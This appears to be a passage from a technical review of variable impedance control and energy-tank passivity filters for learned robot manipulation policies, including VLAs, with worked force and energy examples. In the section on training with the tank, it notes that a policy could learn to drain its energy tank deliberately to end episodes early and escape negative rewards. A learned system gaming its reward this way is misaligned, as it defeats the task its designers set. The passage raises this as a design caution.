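When a policy outputs only positions, the stiffness of the controller beneath it determines how much force a position error causes. If the policy places a sponge 5 mm too deep into a table, the error adds 1 N at 200 N/m but 20 N at 4,000 N/m. Low stiffness in every direction would also let friction drag the sponge off its path. A friction force of 5 N moves it 2.5 cm sideways at 200 N/m, but only about 1 mm at 4,000 N/m. The robot therefore needs low stiffness into the table and high stiffness along it, and on a curved object those directions change as the hand moves. A policy that already predicts the motion from images and force readings can also predict the stiffness.

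### What a policy can output

In reinforcement learning, the action space is the set of outputs a policy can choose. It determines what happens when a surface is not where the policy expects it. The table lists the steady forces, excluding the impact peak, for a robot that should press on a surface with 10 N.

| Output of the policy | Force if the surface is 1 cm nearer | Movement if the surface disappears |
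|---|---|---|
| Joint torques | 10 N | No stopping point until the policy changes the torques |
| Position, with a fixed controller stiffness of 20,000 N/m | 210 N | 0.5 mm |
| Position and a stiffness of 500 N/m | 15 N | 2 cm |
| Force target | 10 N | No stopping point until the target changes |

In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space*, Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues (2019) consider torque commands safer than position or velocity commands in unfamiliar surroundings, because the commanded torque limits the force. But a policy that outputs torques has to learn how to stabilise the arm. In *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks*, Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2019) found that such policies struggled to solve contact tasks robustly, and trained policies to output joint positions and impedance instead. The survey by Zhang and colleagues reports that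 most learned policies for contact-rich tasks now output references for pose, force or impedance rather than torques.

Lower stiffness makes the contact force less sensitive to position errors, but the robot moves further and faster if contact is lost. A spring of stiffness K pressing with force F stores energy F²/(2K). At 10 N, that is 0.1 J for 500 N/m, but 1 J for 50 N/m, where the set-point lies 20 cm beyond the surface. If the contact slips, a 3 kg arm with just enough damping to avoid overshoot reaches about 0.1 m/s at 500 N/m and 0.3 m/s at 50 N/m.

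### From gain schedules to an action space

*Learning variable impedance control* (Buchli and colleagues, 2011) describes an early method for learning a schedule of stiffness values for one movement. The method tries random variations of the movement and its joint stiffness, then averages them, giving more weight to those that performed better. According to Martín-Martín and colleagues, it reduced energy use and still achieved the task, but it needed an initial solution to improve on. It also worked in joint space, which makes the result hard to transfer to a different arm.

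Martín-Martín and colleagues instead trained neural network policies from scratch. Each action specifies a displacement of the hand and the stiffness and damping along each of six axes, three for translation and three for rotation. The policy runs at 20 Hz, and a controller converts its actions into joint torques at 500 Hz. The controller interpolates between successive actions, so the stiffness rises over 50 ms instead of jumping. This lowers the power, but at a constant deflection it adds as much energy as a jump would.

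They compared this action space with joint torques, joint velocities, joint positions, variable joint impedance, and hand positions with a fixed low, medium or high impedance. Each comparison used five training runs on a simulated Panda arm.

- In free motion, every policy passed through four target points except those that output torques or had low fixed impedance.
- When opening a door, policies with medium, high or variable impedance at the hand all came close to full success. High impedance applied more force than necessary, and low impedance could not overcome the door's friction. Medium impedance learned faster than variable impedance because its fixed setting happened to suit the door.
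- When wiping a table of unknown height, variable impedance wiped the largest share of the stain, with a mean force of 28 N. The other policies pressed harder or too lightly to wipe.

The door result shows that a well-chosen fixed stiffness can be as good as a learned one when the contact hardly changes. In the wiping task, the training reward penalised only forces above 40 N, the robot's payload, so it gave no advantage to pressing more gently than that. The policy's mean force of 28 N would exceed the 21 N limit for the abdomen in the bathing benchmark described earlier.

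The policy that performed best in simulation then wiped a real whiteboard without retraining or a force sensor. It succeeded in eight of ten trials, where success meant removing more than three quarters of a drawn line. In one failed trial, the robot moved abruptly and triggered its safety stop. Martín-Martín and colleagues do not report peak forces, so readers cannot tell how hard the robot hit the board at first touch.

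Their policy outputs a gain, which the controller multiplies by the arm's effective inertia at the hand to get the stiffness. That inertia depends on the arm and its posture. A gain of 200 s⁻² gives 600 N/m where the effective mass is 3 kg and 1,000 N/m where it is 5 kg, so a limit on the policy's gain does not set a fixed limit on contact stiffness. When they moved the wiping policy to a different simulated arm, performance dropped significantly, which they attribute to the different forces the two arms produce.

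*RMPs for Safe Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2021) describes this action space's restriction to the hand as both its greatest strength and its greatest weakness. The restriction simplifies learning, but the policy cannot directly control how the elbow moves or how softly it meets an obstacle.

### Compliance from demonstrations

People vary their stiffness while demonstrating a task, but a recording of the motion does not contain it. As Abu-Dakka and Saveriano describe, Calinon and colleagues (2010) set the stiffness from the inverse of the variation between demonstrations, so the robot tracks the path stiffly where the demonstrations agree closely. This fails for a task such as turning a valve, because the valve forces every demonstration onto the same path and the method would make the robot stiff where it should yield to the valve. Peternel and colleagues (2014) recorded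 the demonstrator's muscle activity and translated high activity into high stiffness. Abu-Dakka and Saveriano note that such systems require a complex set-up and long calibration.

In *Adaptive Compliance Policy* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a person guides the robot's hand by its handle while a sensor records the contact force. An algorithm then labels each moment of the demonstration with a low stiffness along the measured force and a high stiffness in all other directions, without trying to recover the person's stiffness. When the force is small, all directions are stiff. As the force rises between two thresholds, the stiffness along it falls linearly from its maximum to its minimum.

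One soft direction is provably enough for the robot to have a motion that does not conflict with any of its contacts. The proof assumes that every contact presses on the robot and that no contacts pinch it from opposite sides, so it does not cover a peg wedged between the walls of a slot. It also neglects inertia and friction, so it applies only to slow motions with light objects, and it gives no upper limit on the contact force.

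The policy is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a planned motion. For each arm, it outputs a reference pose, a virtual target and one stiffness value. The reference pose is where the hand should be, and the virtual target is the set-point that makes the controller's simulated spring exert the demonstrated force at that pose. For a force of 10 N and a stiffness of 500 N/m, the target lies 2 cm beyond the reference pose. The line between the reference pose and the target gives the direction in which the controller should be soft.

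The algorithm averages the recorded force over a one-second window before computing the labels. The labelled stiffness therefore begins to fall shortly before contact, and the policy learns to soften the arm as it approaches. This lowers the force if the surface is nearer than expected, although the arm's moving mass still causes an impact.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on UR5e industrial arms with admittance control. In the first task, a finger flipped up an object by pivoting it against a fixture, and a trial succeeded if the object rotated by more than 70 degrees. In the second, one arm held a vase while another wiped off a drawing in at most three wipes. The comparison policies received the same demonstrations and also took force readings as input, but they output only positions.

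| Policy | Flipping, 100 tests | Flipping against an unstable fixture, 20 of those tests | Wiping, 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive compliance | 96% | 100% | 94% |
| Uniform stiffness of 500 N/m | 23% | 0% | 44% |
| Stiff position control | 14% | 10% | Stopped after the robot repeatedly broke its tool |

All three policies had force readings, so sensing force was not enough by itself. The uniformly soft robot made safe contact with the vase, but friction pulled the sponge off its path. The stiff robot completed the first few wipes, then broke its tool in the fourth test because small position errors caused large forces. Hou and colleagues also tried a policy that predicts force and position without a suitable stiffness, and found it less robust. The success rates and tool breakage suggest that choosing the direction of compliance reduces excessive force, but the paper reports no peak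 forces to show by how much.

### Vision-language-action models that output compliance

Many VLAs still output only positions. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pairs existing VLAs, including π0.5, with a separate vision-language model that interprets the scene and the instruction and sets the stiffness and damping of a variable impedance controller. The paper reports higher success rates and fewer force violations than with the original VLAs, in simulation and on a physical robot. *OmniVIC*, described earlier, takes a similar approach.

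When the VLA chooses the set-point and a separate model chooses the stiffness, neither determines the contact force alone. If the VLA places the set-point 3 cm inside a surface, raising the stiffness from 300 to 600 N/m raises the force from 9 to 18 N. The stiffness model would need the set-point's depth to predict this increase.

*CompVLA* (2026) builds the choice of stiffness into the VLA. Its compliance module takes the planned trajectory as input, so the stiffness can depend on where the robot is about to go. The paper distinguishes this approach from VLAs that take contact signals as input but output only poses. Those models can change the path in response to a force, but they cannot lower the robot's stiffness before the next contact.

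*CompVLA* also notes that high stiffness in the directions where a robot tracks position can cause large transient forces during unexpected contact. The labelling rule of Hou and colleagues has the same weakness because it softens the arm only along the direction of the force that the policy expects. If the side of the tool catches an edge, the arm stays stiff until the policy reacts. At a stiffness of 4,000 N/m, the force reaches 100 N if the set-point moves 2.5 cm past the edge before then.

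Other recent systems apply variable impedance to narrower problems. *Imp-ACT* learns its stiffness values from demonstrations. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose impedance for inserting parts. A learned policy can still break passivity when it raises stiffness, so the controller must account for the energy that each change adds.

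### Stiffness rules that are passive by construction

Some stiffness changes need no energy budget. Abu-Dakka and Saveriano describe a rule by Muratore and colleagues that sets each joint's stiffness to k₀ + ae², where e is the tracking error and k₀ and a are constants. The spring torque, k₀e + ae³, then depends only on e. The spring stores ½k₀e² + ¼ae⁴ and returns all of it as e falls back to zero. With a fixed set-point, it is therefore a passive nonlinear spring, even though its stiffness varies with e.

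Such a rule can still produce a high force. Adapted to motion along a line, a rule with k₀ = 300 N/m and a = 70,000 N/m³ produces 100 N when someone holds the robot 10 cm from its set-point, compared with 30 N for a constant spring of 300 N/m. Lee and Ott (2011) chose the opposite behaviour for robots that people correct by hand. The robot's stiffness falls as it leaves its planned path and rises again only beyond a set distance.

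Learned policies rarely fit this pattern, because the stiffness they set also depends on images, recent forces and the stage of the task. The same deflection can then occur with different stiffnesses, so the robot can return more energy than it absorbed.

### Limiting how fast the stiffness can rise

Kronander and Billard (2016) looked for limits on stiffness and damping that do not depend on the robot's state, so that an engineer can check a planned stiffness profile before the robot moves. They used a Lyapunov function, a non-negative function of the state whose decrease proves that the motion settles. The idea can be worked out for one axis with constant virtual mass M, damping D, stiffness K and deflection x from a fixed set-point. For a positive constant α, take

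V = ½M(ẋ + αx)² + ½(K + αD − α²M)x²

When no external force acts, substituting the equation of motion gives

V̇ = −(D − αM)ẋ² + ½(K̇ + αḊ − 2αK)x²

V therefore cannot rise if

αM ≤ D and K̇ + αḊ ≤ 2αK

If the damping is constant, the largest permitted α is D/M, and the second condition becomes K̇ ≤ 2DK/M. Under this limit, a 3 kg arm with 60 N·s/m of damping must take at least 30 ms to raise its stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m. A 6 kg arm with the same damping must take at least 60 ms. Damping must rise with stiffness to prevent overshoot, and the term αḊ then makes the limit stricter.

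This condition rules out the growing swing described earlier, in which the controller stiffened the spring at every peak, but the proof covers only free motion and does not establish passivity at the contact. If an arm rests against a surface with its spring deflected by 3 cm, the controller could stiffen the spring in 30 ms without breaking the condition, and the spring would gain 0.315 J that the surface did not supply.

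Dinc and colleagues tested Kronander and Billard's condition in simulation with stiffness that switched sharply between 400 and 600 N/m. The condition failed when the virtual mass exceeded 1.5 kg. A heavier arm could still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, an engineer who relies on the condition must reject such a stiffness profile or slow it down.

### Changing the virtual mass

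The controller of Dinc and colleagues lowers the virtual mass to offset the energy added by a rise in stiffness. It checks the actual deflection and speed at every step instead of assuming the worst case, and it adjusts the damping to keep the arm from overshooting. The energy released by lowering the mass depends on the speed. At 0.1 m/s, reducing the virtual mass from 3 to 0.3 kg releases 13.5 mJ, less than the 40 mJ needed to raise the stiffness by 200 N/m at a deflection of 2 cm. At 0.3 m/s, the same reduction releases 122 mJ, which is more than enough.

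The experiments used a Kinova Gen3 arm with a 1,000 Hz control loop. The arm followed a sinusoidal path while its stiffness varied between 400 and 600 N/m, first smoothly and then in sharp steps. With the sharp steps, the energy tank used for comparison ran low after about 15 s, and its controller had to reduce the stiffness.

The method's guarantees are limited in two ways. First, a low virtual mass makes the controller rely heavily on the force sensor. In the version that scales the arm's own inertia, the controller may reduce that inertia to a tenth. The motors must then add nine times the measured contact force, so sensor noise and delay have a large effect. Second, the passivity proof assumes that the force measurement and the model of the arm are accurate.

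The proof also measures power using the hand's velocity relative to its moving set-point, not the hand's actual velocity. If the hand presses on a wall with 10 N while the set-point advances at 0.1 m/s, the calculation counts 1 W of power as coming from the wall. The wall does no work, and the energy comes from the motors. The method therefore controls the energy that stiffness changes add, but not the energy that a policy adds by moving the set-point.

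### Limiting the deflection of the spring

Mühlbauer and colleagues treat the moving set-point as a separate power port, so the energy it supplies appears in the account. One of their methods acts like a lever between the robot and the virtual spring. The spring sees only a fraction d of the actual deflection Δx, so it stores ½d²KΔx² and exerts a force of d²KΔx. When the policy requests a stiffness K_new in place of K_old, the controller computes

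d_new² = (E_d + ½d²K_oldΔx²) / (½K_newΔx²)

where E_d is the energy that damping removed in the last step, and limits d to at most 1. If a stationary arm with a 3 cm deflection receives a request to go from 300 to 1,000 N/m, then E_d is zero and d falls to 0.55. The force stays at 9 N instead of rising to 30 N. As the arm moves and its damper removes energy, d increases and the requested stiffness gradually takes effect.

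Their other method limits how fast the stiffness may rise instead of limiting the deflection. The two methods behave differently when the stiffness changes along only one axis. In a test, the stiffness varied along one axis while a steady 30 N force acted along another, where the requested stiffness remained at 2,000 N/m. Limiting the deflection weakened the spring along both axes, so the position error along the unchanged axis grew, whereas limiting the stiffness rate kept that error constant. If d² fell to 0.5, for example, limiting the deflection would double the error from 1.5 to 3 cm. For a robot that wipes a table, limiting the stiffness rate is usually preferable, because a change in how hard the robot presses should not make it less accurate along the surface.

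Mühlbauer and colleagues compared their approach with an energy tank and with time-domain passivity control on seven-joint arms. In the start-up test, they switched on a spring whose set-point was away from the hand, then pushed the hand with 10 N half a second later. In the impact test, the arm hit a hard obstacle, the set-point kept moving for another half second, and the requested stiffness then jumped. The table gives the energy each controller added in violation of passivity, by their measure. The speeds in brackets are those a 3 kg arm would reach if all that energy became kinetic energy.

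| Controller | Start-up | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Energy tank | 0.036 J (0.15 m/s) | 1.17 J (0.88 m/s) |
| Time-domain passivity control | 0.033 J (0.15 m/s) | 1.01 J (0.82 m/s) |
| Methods of Mühlbauer and colleagues | 0.002 J (0.04 m/s) | 0.015–0.016 J (0.10 m/s) |

The paper reports the impact-test results for its own methods as averages over ten runs and attributes most of the remaining violations to sensor noise.

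The measure favours their methods because it gives no credit for energy that the robot absorbed earlier. It therefore penalises a tank for spending energy that it is allowed to spend, and it penalises the time-domain controller in the same way, because that controller's running sum includes past energy. The 1.17 J and 1.01 J show how much energy each controller could release at a bad moment, which matters to a person near the arm, but they don't prove that either controller broke the passivity inequality over the whole run. Neither test measured the force on a person.

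All of these methods create a mismatch between the stiffness a learned policy requests and the stiffness it gets. If a policy requests 1,000 N/m to free a jammed plug but the controller keeps the stationary arm at 300 N/m, the plug does not move, and the policy may respond by pushing its set-point further in. At a deflection of 3 cm, the controller has withheld 21 N, and moving the set-point another 7 cm would restore that force. A designer can reduce this risk by training the policy with the passivity method active and including the applied stiffness in its observations.

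## Passivity filters around learned policies

An engineer can put an energy tank around a learned policy without knowing how the policy works, because the tank uses only the commands and the motion they produce. The same tank design therefore suits a small reinforcement learning policy, a VLA or a policy that someone else trained. The engineer still has to choose which energy to count against the tank, what the robot should do once the tank is empty, and whether to apply the energy limit during training or only afterwards.

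### A tank around a ready-made policy

Zanella and colleagues added the tank described earlier to a door-opening policy that other researchers had trained and published. In simulation, the policy moves a seven-joint Panda arm to turn the handle of a door whose location changes from run to run. It outputs target joint velocities 50 times per second, and a simple controller converts the velocity errors into motor torques. All positive motor work drains the tank, which never refills, and the tank cuts the torques when it is empty.

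In one experiment, the policy was left unchanged and the tank was filled to the task energy estimated from 100 undisturbed runs. An external force was then applied to the arm, large enough to push its energy use beyond that estimate. With the tank, energy use stopped at the estimated task energy, whereas without it nothing limited the energy the policy used to work against the disturbance.

The experiment confirms that a tank can make an existing policy passive without retraining. It is weaker evidence for using an empty tank as an alarm, because the researchers chose a disturbance strong enough to empty it. A person leaning on the door would raise the energy use and might set off the alarm, but a locked door might not, because a stationary arm draws no energy from the tank.

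### Training with the tank switched on

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A tank that is active while the policy learns violates this assumption, because the tank's level depends on everything the robot has done since the start of the run and the policy does not observe it. The same torque in the same posture moves the arm when the tank holds 2 J and has no effect when the tank is empty.

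Zanella and colleagues propose two remedies. The first adds the tank's level to the policy's observations, although training may then need retuning. The second ends the training run when the tank empties, so that the policy never trains on a robot that doesn't respond to its commands. On a physical robot, ending the run would mean braking the joints.

If a run ends early when the energy tank is empty, the reward at each step must not be negative. A policy that loses one point per step would score −500 if it attempted the task for all 500 steps, but only −50 if it drained the tank at step 50. It could therefore learn to waste energy to end the run sooner.

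One experiment tested early termination on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to swing up and balance, with five training runs per method. The tank initially held as much energy as a policy trained without a tank used for the task. Both methods reached about the same reward and final position error, but the tank slowed learning because it cut exploration short. Once trained, the policy with the tank used less energy for the same task. During training, the policy without a tank sometimes used almost 50 times as much energy, which would matter on a physical robot. The pendulum touches nothing, so the experiment does not show how well the method works during contact.

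### Energy limits in a blind maze

*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025) compares training and filtering on a task in which a Panda arm moves a tool through a maze without a camera, finding its way by touching the walls. The policy receives the tool's position and the force and torque at the wrist. Each action shifts the set-point by up to 3 cm along each horizontal axis and specifies two stiffness values between 300 and 1,000 N/m, one along the movement and one across it. A run fails if the contact force exceeds 40 N.

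The researchers trained some policies with energy limits and others without, then tested both kinds with and without a filter at run time. The tank supplies the energy for the work done by the controller's virtual spring. In training, energy budgets ranged from 4 to 10 J, and limits on the power leaving the tank ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 W. Breaking a limit ended the run. A separate network, the safety critic, learned to predict violations of the force and energy limits, and a recovery policy took over when the predicted risk was high.

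The run-time filter enforces a power limit by scaling down the controller's torques. If the virtual spring pushes with 20 N at 5 cm/s, it delivers 1 W, so a 0.5 W limit halves the torques. The scaling also weakens the damping. When the energy tank reaches its lower limit, the filter stops the stiffness from rising, and the controller behaves as an ordinary impedance controller.

Even when the stiffness is frozen, the policy can still add energy by moving the set-point. Shifting it 3 cm into a wall stores 0.45 J in a spring of 1,000 N/m. According to the published equations, the power limit still applies after the tank is empty, but a limit of 0.5 W allows 30 J per minute. In the design by Zanella and colleagues, the motors stop when the tank is empty, so the tank's initial energy is an upper limit on the energy the motors can supply.

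The first tests used no filter and checked each policy only against the limits from its own training. Each row of the table covers 300 simulated runs, 100 for each of three random seeds.

| Limits during training | Runs completed | Runs that broke the force limit | Runs that emptied the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 N only | 100% | 0 | Not counted |
| 40 N and 4 J | 91.3% | 0 | 26 |
| 40 N and 8 J | 99.3% | 2 | 0 |
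| 40 N, 8 J and 0.7 W | 62% | 0 | 7 |

Policies trained with a budget did not always keep to it, as the 26 empty tanks show. The policies with both energy limits varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. By subtraction, about 107 of their 300 runs neither finished nor broke a limit, which fits the researchers' view that the power limit made the policies too cautious.

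During training, policies with smaller energy budgets generally had fewer force violations, and adding the power limit eliminated them. Some of that improvement may come from the training rules, because an energy violation ends a run before a high force can develop.

The deployment tests then applied a budget of 6 J and a power limit of 0.5 W to every policy. Without the filter, the policy trained only on the force limit consistently exceeded the power limit and scored worst, although it had completed every run when no energy limits applied. With the filter, it completed its runs again, and no policy exceeded an energy limit in any run. The policy trained with a budget of 8 J exceeded the force limit twice even with the filter.

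A filter that enforces a limit naturally improves the score on a test of that limit. Zhang and colleagues take the violations as evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning policies are unstable in contact, and state that passivity requires a power limit as well as an energy budget. However, the passivity inequality bounds only the total energy. Breaking a 0.5 W limit does not prove that an arm will oscillate, and Zhang and colleagues report no oscillation measurements for these runs.

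The comparison of energy use is more informative, because the filter was on for all the policies. The policy trained without energy limits drained its tank fastest. The policy trained with an 8 J limit used less energy and finished slightly sooner on average, so speed alone does not explain the unlimited policy's extra energy use. The policy trained with a 4 J limit used the least energy but took longer.

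On a physical Panda arm, the researchers ran each of the four policies three times. The three policies trained with energy limits completed all nine runs. The fourth, trained without them, failed once by pressing too hard at a turn. It is unclear whether the filter was active during that failure, because the energy plot shows this policy with the filter on, but a caption describes the failed run as non-passive. If all four policies were equally reliable, a single failure in twelve runs would still have a one-in-four chance of occurring with this policy. The trials therefore show that the policies can run on hardware, but are weak evidence that energy-aware training makes failures rarer.

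### A fast shield beneath a VLA

A VLA is usually too slow to react during contact, so *PaCo-VLA* uses it only to propose which object and slot to use, what stage the task has reached, and the virtual mass, damping and stiffness of an admittance controller. The model combines a frozen OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, with a small network trained on 30 episodes. It makes proposals at 50 Hz from 10 Hz camera images, while the shield and the admittance controller run at 250 Hz.

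The shield processes every proposal in the same way:

1. It checks that the values are finite, that the proposal is at most 0.3 s old, and that it fits the current task. If a check fails, it substitutes a recovery setting with lower stiffness and higher damping, and pauses the task.
2. It clips each value to a permitted range. Stiffness, for example, cannot exceed 2,000 N/m.
3. It checks the passivity margin on each axis, 2D − ΔM/Δt ≥ 2d, where ΔM is the change in virtual mass, Δt the time step and d a safety margin of 2 N·s/m. If the margin is too small, it raises the damping D as far as permitted and then reduces the jump in mass.
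4. It charges the tank for the energy that increases in mass and stiffness could add, and applies only as much of the change as the tank can pay for.

Raising the virtual mass from 1 to 2 kg in one 4 ms step makes ΔM/Δt equal to 250 N·s/m, so the damping must be at least 127 N·s/m. The charge in the last step is

A = ½ Σ ΔM⁺ v̄² + ½ Σ ΔK⁺ x̄²

summed over the six axes. The plus signs mean that only increases count, and v̄ and x̄ are assumed upper bounds on speed and deflection. The shield multiplies A by 1.2 as a reserve. Energy that the damping removes from the motion refills the tank.

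Raising the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m with a deflection bound of 3 cm takes 0.315 J from the tank, or 0.378 J with the reserve. A tank with only 0.1 J above its lower limit can supply enough energy for 26% of the increase, so the stiffness rises to about 485 N/m. With the default initial content of 10 J and a lower limit of 0.5 J, the tank could supply the full increase 25 times without a refill, which is ample for a robot that inserts connectors.

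An empty tank blocks the whole proposal, including changes that need no energy, because the shield scales all the changes by the same fraction. Suppose a wiping robot should become stiffer along the surface and softer in the direction it presses. With an empty tank, it can do neither and will keep pressing with its old stiffness. The recovery setting avoids this problem because lowering the stiffness takes no energy from the tank.

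A separate monitor reads the force sensor. It reduces the robot's speed to 40% when the sideways force reaches 15 N and stops the robot at 25 N. It also slows the robot if the force rises faster than 6,000 N/s. At that rate, the force grows by 24 N between two samples at 250 Hz, so the monitor can shorten a hard impact but cannot prevent the first peak.

### Passive trials with excessive force

The first test gave the shield 1,000 proposals designed to break the passivity margin. None broke it after the projection in step 3, compared with 50.5% without the projection. Because the projection enforces exactly the inequality that the test checks, this result confirms that the algorithm works as intended, but it does not measure energy at a physical contact.

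They then compared controllers in simulated connector insertion, with 192 matched trials per controller. A trial counted as safe if it stayed within the force, torque and passivity limits, whether or not the robot inserted the connector.

| Controller | Task success | Safe trials | Passivity violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed admittance | 0% | 97.9% | 0 |
| Rule-based admittance | 25.5% | 100% | 0 |
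| Passivity observer | 25.0% | 99.0% | 0 |
| Energy tank | 26.0% | 99.5% | 0 |
| Force scheduling | 0% | 95.8% | 0 |
| PaCo-VLA | 31.8% | 95.3% | 0 |

PaCo-VLA had the highest success rate and the lowest rate of safe trials. Nine of its 192 trials were unsafe, and since none broke the passivity limit, all nine must have exceeded a force or torque limit. It succeeded in 61 trials and the energy tank succeeded in 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

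The passivity guarantee does not depend on where a proposal comes from, but poor proposals made excessive force more common. In another simulated test, all proposals passed through the same shield. With live images and instructions, PaCo-VLA completed 141 of 144 trials, and all 144 were safe. With random proposals, it completed none, and only 114 were safe.

Adding a safety projection also made existing policies safer without retraining. For the VLA π0.5, the share of safe trials rose from 87.5% to 95.8%, while task success stayed at 26.4%. For OpenVLA, which output its usual actions in this test, the share rose from 73.1% to 82.7%, with task success still below 1%.

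On a physical arm, three controllers each attempted 30 connector insertions. PaCo-VLA succeeded in 27, an energy-tank controller in 18, and a shielded controller without the VLA's task information in 11. These results are evidence that the VLA's proposals help, but they do not establish which controller is safest when something goes wrong, because no run reached the warning level for force. In a harder task, plugging a charging gun into an electric vehicle, PaCo-VLA succeeded in 17 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 4 of 30.

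### Smoother commands into the tank

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, reduced the need for intervention by making the policy's commands smoother. Their policy adjusts a movement primitive, a whole trajectory built as a weighted sum of smooth functions, instead of choosing an unrelated velocity at each step. An impedance controller follows the trajectory, and the tank scales its command 100 times per second by

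γ = min(1, P_max/p, E/(p·Δt))

where P_max is the power limit, E the energy left in the tank and p = |F·v| the absolute value of the power. The tank then loses γpΔt.

Because of the absolute value, both accelerating and braking drain the tank. Bringing a 3 kg arm to 0.5 m/s uses 0.375 J, and stopping it uses another 0.375 J. This makes the energy budget conservative, but when the tank is empty, γ drops to zero and the controller can no longer brake an arm that is still moving.

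The researchers trained the policy in simulated straight corridors and then ran it on a physical arm in a maze about 1 m long, with bends and changes in height. They compared it with a policy that chose a velocity at every step. Both used the same tank, so the comparison isolates the effect of the trajectories.

| Measure in the physical maze | Movement primitives | Step-by-step velocities |
|---|---|---|
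| Success rate | 89% | 60% |
| Peak force (95th percentile) | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Share of the route covered in the time limit | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The force figure leaves out the highest 5% of readings, which add up to one second in a 20 s run. Impact peaks last much less than a second, so the figure may exclude the hardest contacts. Even with the tank, the power sometimes exceeded its limit, although the paper describes the limit as reliably enforced.

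Huang and colleagues report that the tank's frequent interventions made the step-by-step policy hesitant and inefficient. They acknowledge that a fixed budget can be too conservative and that their method needs a suitable starting trajectory.

### Filtering alone or training with the limit

Filtering alone works well when the policy rarely needs more energy than the limit allows. The maze policy trained without energy limits still reached the exit with the filter on, and π0.5 completed as many trials with the safety projection as without it. Training with the limit makes the filter intervene less often and leaves more energy for unexpected events. But it cannot replace the filter, because a trained network can still exceed the limit in situations it has not learned to handle.

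Researchers disagree about whether the filter should also be active during training. Zhang and colleagues train without it because they expect it to prevent the policy from learning to use energy carefully. The filter corrects unsafe actions before they take effect, so the policy would never experience the violations, and the same action could have different results depending on the filter's state.

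*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about filters in general. It proves that training with a filter leads to the best policy that satisfies the safety constraints, provided the filter prevents every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible. Such a filter can act as part of the environment, so the policy can learn to work with it.

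Experimental support comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*. They trained four-legged robots for a game in which each robot tries to reach the other's line and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then kept the filter on while the robot learned to play and when it competed. Their policy won more simulated games than policies from eight other safe-learning methods, including one that ended each training run at a violation. The game treats contact as a fault, so the result may not carry over to manipulation.

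The proof assumes the Markov property, which does not hold if the policy cannot observe the tank's level. Zhang and colleagues left the level out of the observations to keep them compact, so their objection holds for their own design. Adding the level would remove much of the conflict, but the policy would still learn to save energy only if doing so improved its reward. Otherwise, a robot that finishes with 0.1 J in the tank would score as well as one that finishes with 5 J. Tanks are also not the least restrictive filters possible, since they block any command that needs more energy than they hold, including harmless ones such as lifting a load in an empty room.

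*Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the maze study above, describes a related experiment in which a safety critic intervened during training. The critic checked for danger more often than the policy chose actions. Compared with a method without these fast checks, it raised average successes from 10.5 to 81.6 and reduced violations from 271 to 166 over 500 training runs in a maze with a 30 N limit. The best resulting policy succeeded in 196 of 200 tests and broke a limit in 2. Intervening during training evidently need not prevent learning, although this critic was itself a trained network and could not guarantee safety.

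Keeping the filter on during training matters more on a physical robot than in simulation. A filter can stop the robot before it exceeds a limit, whereas ending a run at a violation acts only afterward. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* points out that a tank sets an explicit energy limit that applies during learning as well as use. In simulation, a violation harms nobody, so a designer can let the policy break the limits and learn from the penalties, then add the filter for deployment.

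### What the guarantee assumes

The passivity proofs depend on the hardware and software beneath the policy, although they don't require a model of the policy itself. For instance, the energy calculation of Zanella and colleagues is no longer exact if a faster controller changes the torque between samples. Suppose a motor applies 5 N·m while its joint turns forward by 0.01 rad, then −5 N·m while it turns back, all within one sampling period. The motor does 0.1 J of work, but the calculated change in tank energy is zero because the joint ends where it started. The calculation therefore has to run as fast as the loop that sets the torques, even if the policy runs at 50 Hz.

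If a tank relies on a force sensor, the sensor's errors cause errors in the tank's energy count. If the reading is 1 N too low while the hand moves at 0.1 m/s, the tank misses 0.1 W, or 6 J per minute, as much as the whole budget in the deployment tests of Zhang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues define their tank with the force the controller commands, but in their experiments they calculate power from the force measured at the wrist. In free air that force is close to zero, so a tank based on it would miss most of the energy that accelerates the arm. A 3 kg arm moving at 1 m/s would then carry 1.5 J into its next contact, and the tank would have counted almost none of it.

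The proof for *PaCo-VLA* assumes that the admittance controller is passive when its settings stay constant, apart from a small numerical error in each sample. Slow sampling, delay or a flexible joint could break this assumption without any change in the settings, and the tank would not detect it. A numerical error of 1 mJ per sample at 250 Hz also adds up to 0.25 J per second. The energy deducted from the tank for a rise in stiffness depends on the assumed bound on deflection. If the bound is 3 cm but the actual deflection is 6 cm, the stiffness change adds four times as much energy as the formula predicts.

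Some designs leave part of the controller outside the tank. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026) describes a controller for moving objects together with a person. Its tank scales only the force that moves the hand in a straight line and leaves out the torques that turn the hand. Because of how the arm's mass is distributed, these torques can also push the hand sideways, and the paper acknowledges that the tank does not count this work.

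Like the method of Dinc and colleagues, *PaCo-VLA* measures speed relative to a moving reference, so it wrongly counts energy that the motors supply by moving the set-point as coming from the object. The damping term also adds energy to the tank for this relative motion. If a connector is stuck while the reference advances, the force can therefore rise steadily while the system still counts as passive, and only the separate force monitor would stop the rise.

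## Speed, mass and energy limits drawn from human injury data

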